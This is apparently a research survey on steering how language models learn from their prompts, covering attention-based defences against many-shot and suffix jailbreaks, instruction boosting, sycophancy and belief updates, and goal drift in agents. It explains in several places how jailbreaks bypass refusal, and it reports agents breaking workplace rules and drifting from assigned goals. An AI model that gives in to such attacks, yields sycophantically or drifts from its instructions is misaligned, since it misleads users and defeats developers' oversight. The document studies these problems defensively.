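*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured how much attention four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights gave to a harmful request during an attack. Its *attention rate* is the attention the prompt's last token gives to the request when the attack text surrounds it, divided by the attention that token gives to the request when the request appears alone. The paper calculated this rate for every head in every layer.

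The first attack Hu and colleagues studied automatically searches for a 60-token string that makes the model comply when added after the request. Over 2,000 steps of the search, the median attention rate in Gemma 2 fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3, and the other models showed the same pattern. Other attacks have no such steps, so they took finished attack prompts and replaced between an eighth and all of the text around the request with the letter "x". The more of the attack they left in place, the more often it succeeded and the less attention the request received. Many-shot prompts followed the same pattern, but memory limits kept them to 8 examples each, far fewer than Anil and colleagues had needed to get consistent results from Claude 2.0.

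We should expect some loss of attention, because any added text takes a share. Masking with "x" keeps the prompt at roughly the same length, so length alone can't explain the trend. But readable text may receive more attention than a string of x's whether or not it is part of an attack, so harmless conversation of the same length would have been a better comparison.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared attacks that worked with attacks that failed. They took harmful requests that three models refused in plain form (198 for Qwen, 130 for Llama and 32 for Mistral) and wrapped them in jailbreak text. The wrappers drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. They also sampled 100 replies to a single wrapped request. In Llama and Gemma, a simple classifier could predict from the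 running vector or the feed-forward output whether the model would comply, but broad attention statistics did not explain the difference.

Hu and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the prompt, while Gautam and colleagues mostly measured it from the tokens of the request itself. Slipping may therefore still contribute to an attack, but a model can refuse a harmful request even when its attention to the request falls.

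### Sharpening every head

Hu and colleagues' defence, Attention Sharpening, lowers the temperature for the tokens of the prompt in every head. As the model writes its reply, the prompt as a whole keeps the share of attention it had before, P, and only the division within the prompt changes:

wⱼ = P·exp(sⱼ/T) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/T)

Hu and colleagues chose a temperature for each model and tested it on prompts from four attack methods, including many-shot jailbreaking. They included only prompts that had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defence is 100%. They measured answer quality by win rate, the share of 805 ordinary requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

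| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without | Win rate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.50% | 78.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.13% | 75.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.83% | 84.35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 87.14% | 84.41% |
| Average | 51% | 83.15% | 80.72% |

The fall from 100% to 51% may overstate the method's effect, because models choose their words partly at random and some of these prompts might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. An older defence, Token Highlighter, did slightly better on both averages (48% and 82.91%), but it needs an extra gradient computation for each prompt.

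In a second test, which has a better baseline, Hu and colleagues reran the automatic search against the defended models so that the attack could adapt. The attack succeeded 42% of the time on average with no sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. The more vulnerable models benefited most. Success against Qwen fell from 63% to 11%, while success against Llama fell only from 11% to 9%. Neither test gives a separate figure for many-shot prompts.

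Sharpening favours the tokens that already have the highest scores, and these may not be part of the request. Hu and colleagues explain how the defence could work in either case. If attention concentrates on the harmful request, the model's safety training takes effect. If it concentrates on the attack text, the model may misunderstand the request and fail to give a relevant harmful answer.

The second reason is doubtful for many-shot attacks. The surrounding text in these attacks consists of examples of compliance, and a model that concentrates on them may become more likely to comply. If the request has a score of 1 and each of four examples has a score of 2, the request's share of attention is 8% at normal temperature and 3% at a temperature of 0.5. Whether sharpening helps or harms therefore depends on scores that the attacker can influence by choosing the examples.

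Sharpening also concentrates a head's attention on a few shots, unless all the shots have the same score, in which case attention stays evenly divided. In the small mathematical model of Anil and colleagues, a head learns by averaging over all the shots, so concentrating on a few would make its estimate noisier. That could slow learning from harmful examples, but it would also reduce accuracy for a user who supplies many varied examples of a legitimate task.

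### Giving instructions more weight

Other methods favour specific text within the prompt. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark part of the prompt for emphasis. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of the unmarked text by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. This is equivalent to a boost of 4.6 for the marked text, the strongest in the table above.

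To select the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked high on every task. LLaMA-7B did best with 50 to 100 steered heads and less well when every head was steered. Average accuracy on four tasks was 67% with a plain prompt, 73% with three worked examples, and 86% with PASTA, even when the task being tested had not been used to select the heads.

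Strong emphasis can also make a model worse at using the content that an instruction applies to. One task asked for a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. With attention heads selected partly on this task, GPT-J produced valid JSON 92% of the time, up from 29%, but the share of its answers with the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to long conversations. They tracked one attention head in LLaMA2-7B and found that the system message's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had been diluted evenly over all tokens, the share would have declined smoothly. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the system message's share π with π^k, where k lies between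 0 and 1, and scales the other weights down to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20% and a share of 1% becomes 10%. Smaller shares get a larger relative boost, so split-softmax resists dilution better than a fixed boost does. Li and colleagues note that they observed only that attention to the system message and how well the model follows it decline together.

SpotLight, a method from 2025, sets a minimum share and raises the instruction's scores in any head that falls below it. In the example above, a 20% target would lift the instruction's share at 256 shots from 1% to 17%. (It falls slightly short because softmax rescales the weights after the boost.)

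Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, introduced InstABoost, which adds the same boost to the instruction's scores in every head and layer, and compared it with two more complex methods, PASTA and SpotLight. On tasks that asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to express an emotion, the model succeeded 69% of the time with the instruction alone, 88% with InstABoost, 93% with SpotLight and 53% with a difference-in-means vector. At higher strengths, the vector made the text repetitive, while SpotLight kept it fluent but let the answers drift off the question. When a user asked for a definition of art and the instruction called for sadness, the model wrote about sadness and didn't define art. InstABoost did not improve question answering, where the model already scored 62.5% with the instruction alone.

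Guardieiro and colleagues also analysed boosting mathematically. They treat the prompt as a set of rules, some from the instruction and some from competing text, which push the model's next step in different directions. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at a given step, a boost of B multiplies the force that competing text needs to override the instruction by

(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

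The factor is 2.3 with one instruction rule, four competing rules and a boost of 2, but only 1.02 with 256 competing rules, so the boost then adds almost nothing.

A test of the theory used a small transformer trained for logical deduction, in which repeating a disruptive phrase at the end of the prompt eventually makes the reasoning fail. With a larger boost, two of the three kinds of failure took more repetitions to appear, much as a fixed shift delays a tipping point. Accuracy on undisturbed problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

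### Whether attention measures influence

An attention weight determines how much of a token's value a head passes on, but not what the value contains. For example, a token with a weight of 0.6 whose value adds 0.1 to the score of the word "Yes" contributes 0.06. A token with a weight of 0.4 whose value adds 1 contributes 0.4, nearly seven times as much.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, base their method, V-Steer, on this product. For token t and a candidate next word, the direct contribution through one head is

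contribution = wₜ·(r·Ovₜ)

Here vₜ is the token's value, O is the matrix that carries the head's output into the running vector, and r is the vector that turns the running vector into the word's score. V-Steer adds up these contributions separately for a system instruction and a conflicting user instruction. In every head where the user instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the system instruction's values by 3.5 and the user instruction's values by 0.25. The attention weights stay the same, so no other token gains or loses influence within that head.

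In one set of simple conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system instruction 6.6% of the time. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" raised this to 10.8%, and V-Steer raised it to 85.6%. Steering the attention weights, with equal tuning effort, reached 58% to 79% across this benchmark's settings. It took 2.4 times as long per token as V-Steer or no steering.

V-Steer was weaker on a broader benchmark's safety tests. It raised Llama's score from 15.2 to 39.1, while a version of Llama that other researchers had retrained scored 85.5. V-Steer also lowered scores on two safety tests, by 8.6 and 7.5 points, when the two instructions agreed.

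A cruder version treats the whole user message as the conflicting text. This lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 66.1% to 57.6%, because the user message contains the question. Multiplying the user message's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25 limited the accuracy loss to 1.9 points and still raised compliance with the system instruction to 60.6% in a similar set of conflicts.

Attention weights can be informative even when they do not cause the behaviour. Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, trained a classifier to detect jailbreaks from the attention that a small model, Phi-2, gave to its system message. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.86 on both familiar and newly invented attacks. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. A classifier based on the meaning of the text scored 0.85 on the familiar attacks but only 0.67 on the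 new ones. These results show that attacks affect the attention pattern, but not that restoring the pattern would stop them.

Gautam and colleagues trained a small set of added weights until the model's attention over a wrapped prompt resembled its attention over the plain one. Against jailbreaks, this worked about as well as making the running vectors match. They also tested in-context learning, using up to 32 biographical facts that together suggest a particular person, such as a dictator. The model may then adopt that person's character. Training the model to give the same replies as it did without the facts stopped it from adopting the identity. Matching attention protected it only partly, so the effect of the facts evidently does not depend only on where the model attends.

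### Removing individual heads

Induction heads are one of two types of attention head that are obvious targets for weakening in-context learning. They copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A head in an earlier layer first adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, which lets the induction head attend to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. In a many-shot prompt, the marker that opens the assistant's reply has occurred many times before, so an induction head at that marker would attend to the first words of the earlier replies and make similar words more likely.

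The outputs of *task-carrying heads* at the end of the prompt form a vector that represents the task itself, such as translating a word or giving its opposite. Todd and colleagues (2023) found that adding this *function vector* to a new prompt can steer the model towards the task. In a many-shot attack, the task might be to answer every request. Removing either type of head could weaken the attack, but the model also uses these heads to learn from every legitimate set of examples, including the film reviews.

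Safety researchers have mostly chosen heads by their effect on a particular attack. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which the reply already begins with words of agreement. They inserted each head's output from a successful attack into a run that ended in refusal, to find the heads that mattered most. They then removed those heads one at a time, calling a head a *continuation head* if the attack became less successful without it and a *safety head* if the attack became more successful. The table shows attack success on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat after they removed three heads.

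| Test set | All heads | Without three continuation heads | Without three random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

The control with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters, but most of the attacks that had succeeded before still worked. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five was more effective, lowering the attack success rates to 4.4%, 16% and 16%.

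Deng and colleagues combined the two types in a method that runs the model three times for every new token: once normally, once with stronger safety heads and once with stronger continuation heads. It then takes the difference between the last two runs' token scores and adds a multiple of it to the normal scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 36% to 9% on JailbreakBench and from 68% to 7% on MaliciousInstruct, but accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 72.5% to 61.6%. A copy of the model trained to imitate the result kept the safety gains, scored 71.9% on the instruction-following test and needed only one run per token. Deng and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts.

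*ASGuard* (2025) reports similarly small effects from removing heads. Ablating the heads linked to an attack based on verb tense lowered its success by 4 to 13%, compared with 1 to 2% for the same number of random heads. Scaling each component of those heads' outputs by its own factor worked much better, cutting the success rate from 42% to 13%. But scaling ten random heads the same way cut it to 25%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on finding the right heads.

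Gautam and colleagues got the opposite result for scaling. They multiplied the output of selected heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, or added a bias to their attention scores, and saw only weak and inconsistent changes in how often models complied with jailbreaks. Removing the heads reduced compliance much more and barely changed the answers to harmless instructions, though they still regard removal as a coarse edit. Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement, since Deng and colleagues used factors of up to five and *ASGuard* scales each component separately.

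Scaling a head's output is a poor way to set an update rate if halving the output does not give roughly half the effect of removing the head. A developer would want to reduce learning gradually, but for these heads a single scaling factor tended to change it abruptly and unreliably.

### Whether the update rate changes

Extra shots could make a harmful answer more likely because they are evidence that the assistant complies with such requests and because they take attention away from the request and the system message. A method that only restores attention to the request may help the model detect that the request is harmful without changing what it has learned from the shots.

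The insult version of many-shot jailbreaking could distinguish the two, because its final question contains nothing to refuse, however closely the model reads it. If sharpening or boosting reduced the insults as the number of shots grew, it would be acting on what the model learns from the examples. None of these attention studies ran this test or measured log odds at a range of shot counts.

In the softmax example, a fixed boost of 2 to the instruction reduces the combined attention on the shots to 28% of its normal level with four shots, 52% with 16, 79% with 64, and 94% with 256. This suggests that a fixed boost would interfere most with a user who gives four examples of a format, and least with an attacker who supplies hundreds. SpotLight's minimum share avoids this problem because it does nothing until the instruction's share falls below the target. With a 20% target, however, 256 shots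 would still keep 84% of their normal attention.

Scaling the values comes closer to lowering the update rate. If V-Steer multiplies the values of all the shots by 0.25, their direct contribution through the steered heads falls to a quarter, whether there are four shots or 256. Later layers might amplify the remaining contribution. Zeng and colleagues also tested pairs of conflicting instructions, not long runs of examples. The developer would also have to mark which part of the prompt to suppress, because an attacker's invented exchanges and a user's worked examples can both arrive in a user message, and scaling the whole message weakens them equally.

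## Changing how readily a model revises its answers

A prompt can change a model's answers even if it contains no examples. A user may insist that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or a retrieved document may give a newer figure than the model's training data did. The effect of such a statement on the answer need not depend on how much the model learns from each example in a prompt, and researchers have found ways to change that effect directly.

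### Measuring a belief update

A *belief update* is the movement in the log odds of an answer after a claim about that answer appears in the prompt. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, calculate it for a claim that asserts answer t as

update = (log odds of t with the claim) − (log odds of t without it)

If a user's claim raises the probability of "Sydney" from 10% to 60%, its log odds rise from −2.2 to 0.4, an update of 2.6. If a claim only casts doubt on the model's answer, the update is how far the log odds of that answer fall.

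A claim gives the model an answer to a question it could have answered from its weights, whereas with shots the model has to infer a rule from a pattern and apply it to a new input whose answer isn't in the prompt. The belief equation expresses its evidence in the same log odds, but it was fitted to shots, so its update rate may not apply to claims.

### A direction for context or prior knowledge

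In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the place in a model where it chooses between its context and its prior knowledge. They gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and added an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. The right answer is France under the first instruction and England under the second. Their measure, *pair accuracy*, counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions.

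They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of this task. Then they ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. At layer 16 they trained a single direction u, of length 1, so that exchanging only the part of the activation along u would also switch the answer. Finally, they deleted the written instruction and set that part by hand:

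h ← h − (u·h)u + c·u

Here h is the activation at the last token, and c is 6 for context and −6 for prior knowledge.

The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% this way, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the original Instruct model, which had never been trained on the task. This was well above that model's result with written instructions. The base model scored 0% without examples because it had not been trained to follow instructions, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better with steering than with the instruction. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to use a distinction it already had. Across versions of the model, pair accuracy correlated at 0.908 with the distance along u between the activations for the two instructions.

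Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. The control worked best when the model could copy the answer straight from the context, and less well when the context changed only one step of a calculation.

Setting the activation along u to a fixed value removes differences between prompts that adding a vector would preserve. Suppose that weak evidence in the context puts the activation at 2 along u and strong evidence puts it at 5. Adding −6 gives −4 and −1, which are still 3 apart, while setting the value to −6 makes them equal. Evidence that acts only through this direction then has no effect, so setting the value could in principle reduce the update rate as well as shift the starting point. Testing this requires evidence of varying strength.

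Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, ran such a test on a related method. They built a difference-in-means vector from questions alone and the same questions after a conflicting passage, and added it at the last token in one layer. On one set of factual conflicts, Gemma-2-9B answered from prior knowledge 33% of the time without steering, 81% with this vector, and 59% with the method of Minder and colleagues. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 57% with the vector and 54% with Minder and colleagues' method. The table shows how Llama responded as the evidence in the context grew stronger. The gap in log odds is calculated from the two percentages.

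| Strength of the evidence | Prior answer, no steering | Prior answer, with steering | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7% | 56.8% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 30.5% | 55.2% | 1.03 |
| 4 | 25.4% | 53.6% | 1.22 |
| 8 | 17.1% | 47.9% | 1.49 |

A pure shift would produce the same gap in every row. Here the gap widens because the stronger evidence lowered the log odds by 0.90 without steering and by only 0.36 with it. That looks like a lower update rate, even though the method adds a fixed vector. But the percentages are shares of questions, and averaging over easy and hard questions can distort the gaps. Log odds for individual questions would show whether steering lowers the update rate.

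The same vector improved performance on some tasks that depend on retrieved text. Steering Llama towards the context raised its score on a test with deliberately false documents from 62% to 82%, but raised its score on an instruction-following test only from 33.6% to 35.0%. Steering all the time would lose some correct answers in either direction. Lou and colleagues tested this on questions that the model had answered correctly and that came with no conflicting passage. Steering towards the context lowered accuracy from 100% to between 86% and 92% on four datasets, and steering towards prior knowledge lowered it to between 81% and 98%.

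### Dials for a single instruction

Other researchers have trained controls for how strongly a model follows one particular instruction. *DIAL* (2026) starts from an existing technique, classifier-free guidance, which runs the model on the request twice, with and without the instruction, and combines the two sets of probabilities. With r for the adherence level (the paper writes α), the log odds between any two candidate next words become

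L = L(without) + r·(L(with) − L(without))

The adherence level r is an update rate for one instruction, because it multiplies how far that instruction moves the log odds. If the log odds are −2 without the instruction and 1 with it, the instruction moves them by 3. Setting r to 0.5 halves that shift to 1.5, which gives log odds of −0.5, and setting r to 2 doubles it to 6, which gives log odds of 4.

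Running the model twice for every token takes extra computation, so *DIAL* trains a small adapter to approximate the result in one run. The adapter takes the instruction and the chosen level as input and edits the activations in one layer at every token. To train it, *DIAL* samples levels between 0.5 and 2, generates replies with the steered model, and adjusts the adapter until the steered model's probabilities resemble those from the double run. The model's own weights stay fixed.

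On Gemma-2-9B, the score for expressing a requested concept rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2 as the level went from 0.5 to 2. Telling the model in words how strongly to follow the instruction gave less precise control. Results were weaker for instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. The adapter alone satisfied 54% of those prompts at the highest level, compared with 73% for a written instruction and 77% for the two together. High levels can also make replies less coherent.

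The formula could in principle also control learning from examples in the prompt. If one of the two runs above included the examples and the other left them out, r would multiply their whole effect on the log odds, however many there were, which is the same as multiplying γ by r. *DIAL* tests only instructions, and a developer would still have to identify the examples to leave them out of the second run.

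### Who makes the claim

A developer who makes a model less responsive to claims usually wants to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's views even when those views are wrong. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings rewards agreement. Shapira and colleagues argue that agreeing with a user's false belief is largely an instance of a more general tendency to revise answers in response to information in the context and give unsupported claims too much weight.

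The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They added to each question a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible. They kept the claim the same and changed who made it.

Claims from experts, textbooks and several sources in agreement changed the models' answers far more often than the user's opinion did. The user had more influence than an unnamed third party. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, the models followed the source more often as the figure rose. When the user backed one wrong answer and a source described as more trustworthy backed another, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

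The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. One version of the prompt said that the user would see the answer, and the other said that only a private grader would. The false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both. The researchers checked that the models had understood the difference by adding a second task in which the best choice depended on who would receive the reply. Trying to please the user in the moment therefore explains little of the effect, though training on human approval may still have caused it.

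They then compared the models' responses to users and to credible sources. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim pointed to the right one.

| Model | Adopts the user's claim | Adopts a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 also rejected most claims from credible sources, and the better source raised its adoption rate by only six points. A test of sycophancy alone would miss this and make Opus 5 look much better than the other model. Part of the contrast may come from how confident each model was in its first answer. To rule that out, the researchers also varied the treatment within a single model. They tried two system messages that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and, on two open models, activation steering. These measures reduced adoption of credible sources' claims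 along with users' claims, even though the system messages mentioned only the user. The two reductions were correlated at 0.87 across the frontier models and 0.90 across the open ones.

### Removing 1,000 weights

To find out whether the two kinds of updating share machinery, Shapira and colleagues disabled part of the network. They collected 512 cases in which a model had given in to a user's unsupported doubt or wrong suggestion. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on those replies and so make them less likely:

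predicted change in loss = −w·(∂ℓ/∂w)

They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, ranked the rest by this estimate, and set the top 1,000 to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they considered. The data they used to choose these weights contained no claims from outside sources.

After the targeted removal, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave in to the user on 37.5% of new questions, down from 57.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The next table gives the average belief update before and after the targeted removal. The model's first answer was right in the top two rows and wrong in the bottom two.

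| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The removal weakened every kind of update. In Llama, it reduced the effect of a user's wrong claim by 35% and the effect of a correct claim from a reliable source by 53%, so it most weakened the updates worth keeping. The result was better in Qwen, where the wrong claim lost 42% of its effect and the correct claim lost 25%.

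When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the chosen weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the first set. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a selection based on factual recall gave 1% or less. The two kinds of updating therefore share some weights, but far from all.

The removal did little harm to Llama's accuracy on trivia questions, which fell from 62.4% to 61.6%. One of the system messages cut sycophancy further, to 21.8%, but it also lowered trivia accuracy to 37.2%. Activation steering did worst, leaving sycophancy at 55.0% and trivia accuracy at 21.6%.

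### Claims and shots can come apart

The researchers also checked whether the altered models could still learn from examples. They replaced the labels in two classification tasks with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar" and reassigned the words for every query, so a model could work out their meaning only from the 8 or 12 examples in the prompt. After the removal, Llama's score on film reviews went from 90% to 88%, and Qwen's from 62% to 68%. On news topics, Llama's score went from 42% to 43%, and Qwen's from 35% to 39%.

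With 100 queries per task, these differences could be due to chance. The news scores are weak evidence, because guessing among four labels would give 25% and the models had little ability to lose. The best evidence is Llama's result on film reviews, where a score near 90% could have fallen a long way. In that case at least, a change that halved the effect of some claims left learning from shots intact.

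A defence against sycophancy may therefore do nothing against many-shot jailbreaking. A model could hold firm when a user argues with it and still follow 256 examples of misconduct. Shapira and colleagues did not test harmful shots or long prompts. Their labels also had no earlier meaning for the shots to override, whereas harmful shots have to override safety training. Repeating the test with permuted labels, where "positive" means negative, would show whether the separation holds when shots contradict what the model already knows.

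The results on credible sources suggest that a general reduction in updating also makes a model resist accurate corrections, not just misleading claims. Suppose a model has given a wrong answer and the right answer has log odds of −3. A reliable document would normally raise the log odds by 4, to 1, and the model would correct itself. If a developer halves the effect of every claim, the document raises them only to −1, and the model keeps its wrong answer.

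Training can produce the same problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers when users objected. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model dropped correct answers under pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often after reading a supporting note. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, the correction rate fell by 48.9 points.

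The trade-off is common but not universal. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased corrections from the notes by 9.6 points. Training on both goals together helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve on both in at least one of the four datasets.

Ma and colleagues found that yielding and correcting relied on many of the same components inside the models. On one dataset, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most important feed-forward units. The average activation shifts from pressure and evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosines from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). At a cosine of 0.6, pushing the activation back by one unit along the pressure direction also pushes it back by 0.6 along the evidence direction. Removing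 the shared part of each vector before steering raised the number of settings that improved corrections without increasing yielding, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36.

### What a selective control needs

A selective control has to treat parts of the same prompt differently. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) first ask the model to quote any user pressure and any relevant information in the prompt. While the model answers, their method reduces its attention to the pressure tokens and increases its attention to the information tokens.

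In models with gated delta-rule layers, the method also changes the write strength β, which is the layer's learning rate for each token. For tokens of pressure, it multiplies β by a constant below 1. For tokens of information, it moves β part of the way towards 1. With both constants at 0.5, a β of 0.4 becomes 0.2 for pressure and 0.7 for information. The experiments test single claims, not sequences of examples in the prompt.

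In the hardest test, the user asserted one wrong answer while a passage supported another answer, which the model was supposed to adopt. The method reduced how often Qwen3.5-9B followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5% and raised how often it adopted the passage's answer from 44.0% to 58.2%. These gains depended on the choice of tokens. In the separate tests of pressure and information, the model followed information 54.1 percentage points more often than pressure, but only 11.8 points more often when the method acted on the same number of random tokens.

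He et al. thus show that a control can lower one kind of updating while raising another. Their benchmark always treats the passage as the correct answer, even though many passages are deliberately false. A real system would also have to judge whether a passage is trustworthy. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a document and the method could amplify its influence.

That decision depends partly on the source of the text. Software that hosts a model can record whether text came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier replies. The wording is a poor substitute for that record. Shapira and colleagues found that a user who merely reported a lookup tool's answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself did.

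The control must also take account of the evidence. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether an update is warranted should depend on the support available when the model answers, because even a credible source can be wrong, and a guess can be right without any support. A model that simply discounted everything from users would ignore a user's calculation even when its steps were correct.

*Authority*, meaning what a source is entitled to decide, also matters. A user who labels film reviews "foo" and "bar" can decide what the labels mean without giving evidence, but has no such authority over medical facts or whether the assistant should help with a crime. Invented replies in a many-shot attack fail on source, because the model never wrote them, and on authority, because a user's examples cannot cancel the developer's safety rules. Worked examples of abusive messages for a moderation task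 may look much the same, but they serve a purpose the user is entitled to request.

### What weaker learning would cost

Without that selectivity, weaker learning from the prompt would do the most harm on tasks whose content is missing from the model's training. *CL-bench* (2026) consists of tasks that depend on new or obscure material supplied in the prompt. Removing that material from 1,000 of the tasks lowered the success rate of GPT-5.1, the best model tested, to 0.9%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that the prompts average 10,400 tokens and that 71.6% of the tasks' requirements come from explicit statements, with only 2.0% coming from implicit examples. A control that reduced the influence of statements would therefore do much more damage on these tasks than one that acted only on shots.

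Many-shot learning matters most for specialised tasks. *AdapShot* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found large gains from hundreds of examples, and continuing gains on tasks with many possible labels. A user sorting messages into a hundred categories needs at least a hundred examples to show each category once. With the illustrative constants used earlier, halving the update rate would raise the number of examples needed from 400 to 1,600, which might not fit in the context window.

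Less can be lost on tasks that models already do well. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared prompts containing 8 examples with prompts containing several hundred on two mathematics tests and a science test.

| Test | 8 shots | 250 or 400 shots |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| GPQA | 57.1% | 56.7% |

Extra examples can do harm. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) studied settings where examples already helped less than asking the model to reason step by step. Replacing random examples with ones retrieved for the question lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%, partly because the longer prompts impaired reasoning and partly because the examples drew the model away from the question. In cases like these, making the model respond less to examples might improve its answers.

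The prompt also holds the working history of an *agent*, a model that carries out a long task by taking actions and reading their results. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had a 200,000-token context window with one that had a million-token window on 42 long tasks. Both could keep notes and files outside the window, but the version with the longer window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Some of that advantage may come from looking up earlier details and some from adapting to what had worked, and a control that reduced the influence of the whole history would risk weakening both.

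## Goals that drift as the context fills

Every action an agent takes and every result it reads is added to its context, so after a few hours the original instructions may be a tiny part of the text. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal as its context grows.

Suppose an agent manages an investment fund. Its system message tells it to put low carbon emissions first, but its history is full of purchases made for profit. If it keeps buying for profit, this is goal drift in the strict sense only if the instruction is still in the context and still valid, and the agent is continuing the pattern of its past purchases. There are other possible explanations. The software that runs the agent may have cut the instruction from the context. The fund's owners may have changed the goal, in which case the agent is right to follow the new one. Or an outsider may have planted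 text to mislead the agent.

Some researchers use "goal drift" more loosely. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) applies it to *compaction*, in which software replaces a long history with a summary to free up space. After three rounds, 53% of a project's constraints had disappeared. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues ran agents in simulated workplaces where a forbidden action was available. The agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none when it included them. Restoring the missing text can fix this kind of forgetting, but a drifting agent can still read its instruction, so it needs a different remedy.

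### The trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built an experiment around a fund manager like this one. Each step represents a quarter of a year, in which the agent reads market news and uses tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks suit a goal of low emissions and others a goal of high profit, so the researchers can score the agent's purchases without relying on what it says about its goals.

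In one setting, the agent receives emails and news articles that argue for the other goal but never order it to switch. In another, called goal switching, the system message tells the agent to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, and then return to reducing emissions. By the time it should switch back, the agent's history consists of profit-seeking trades, and more than 95% of its portfolio is in the wrong stocks. A third setting combines the two.

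Arike and colleagues calculated two scores by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no earlier holdings:

drift through action = (share of budget put into the right stocks in the baseline) − (same share in the test)

drift through inaction = (share of the final portfolio in the wrong stocks in the test) − (same share in the baseline)

Negative results count as zero. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift through action is 0.2.

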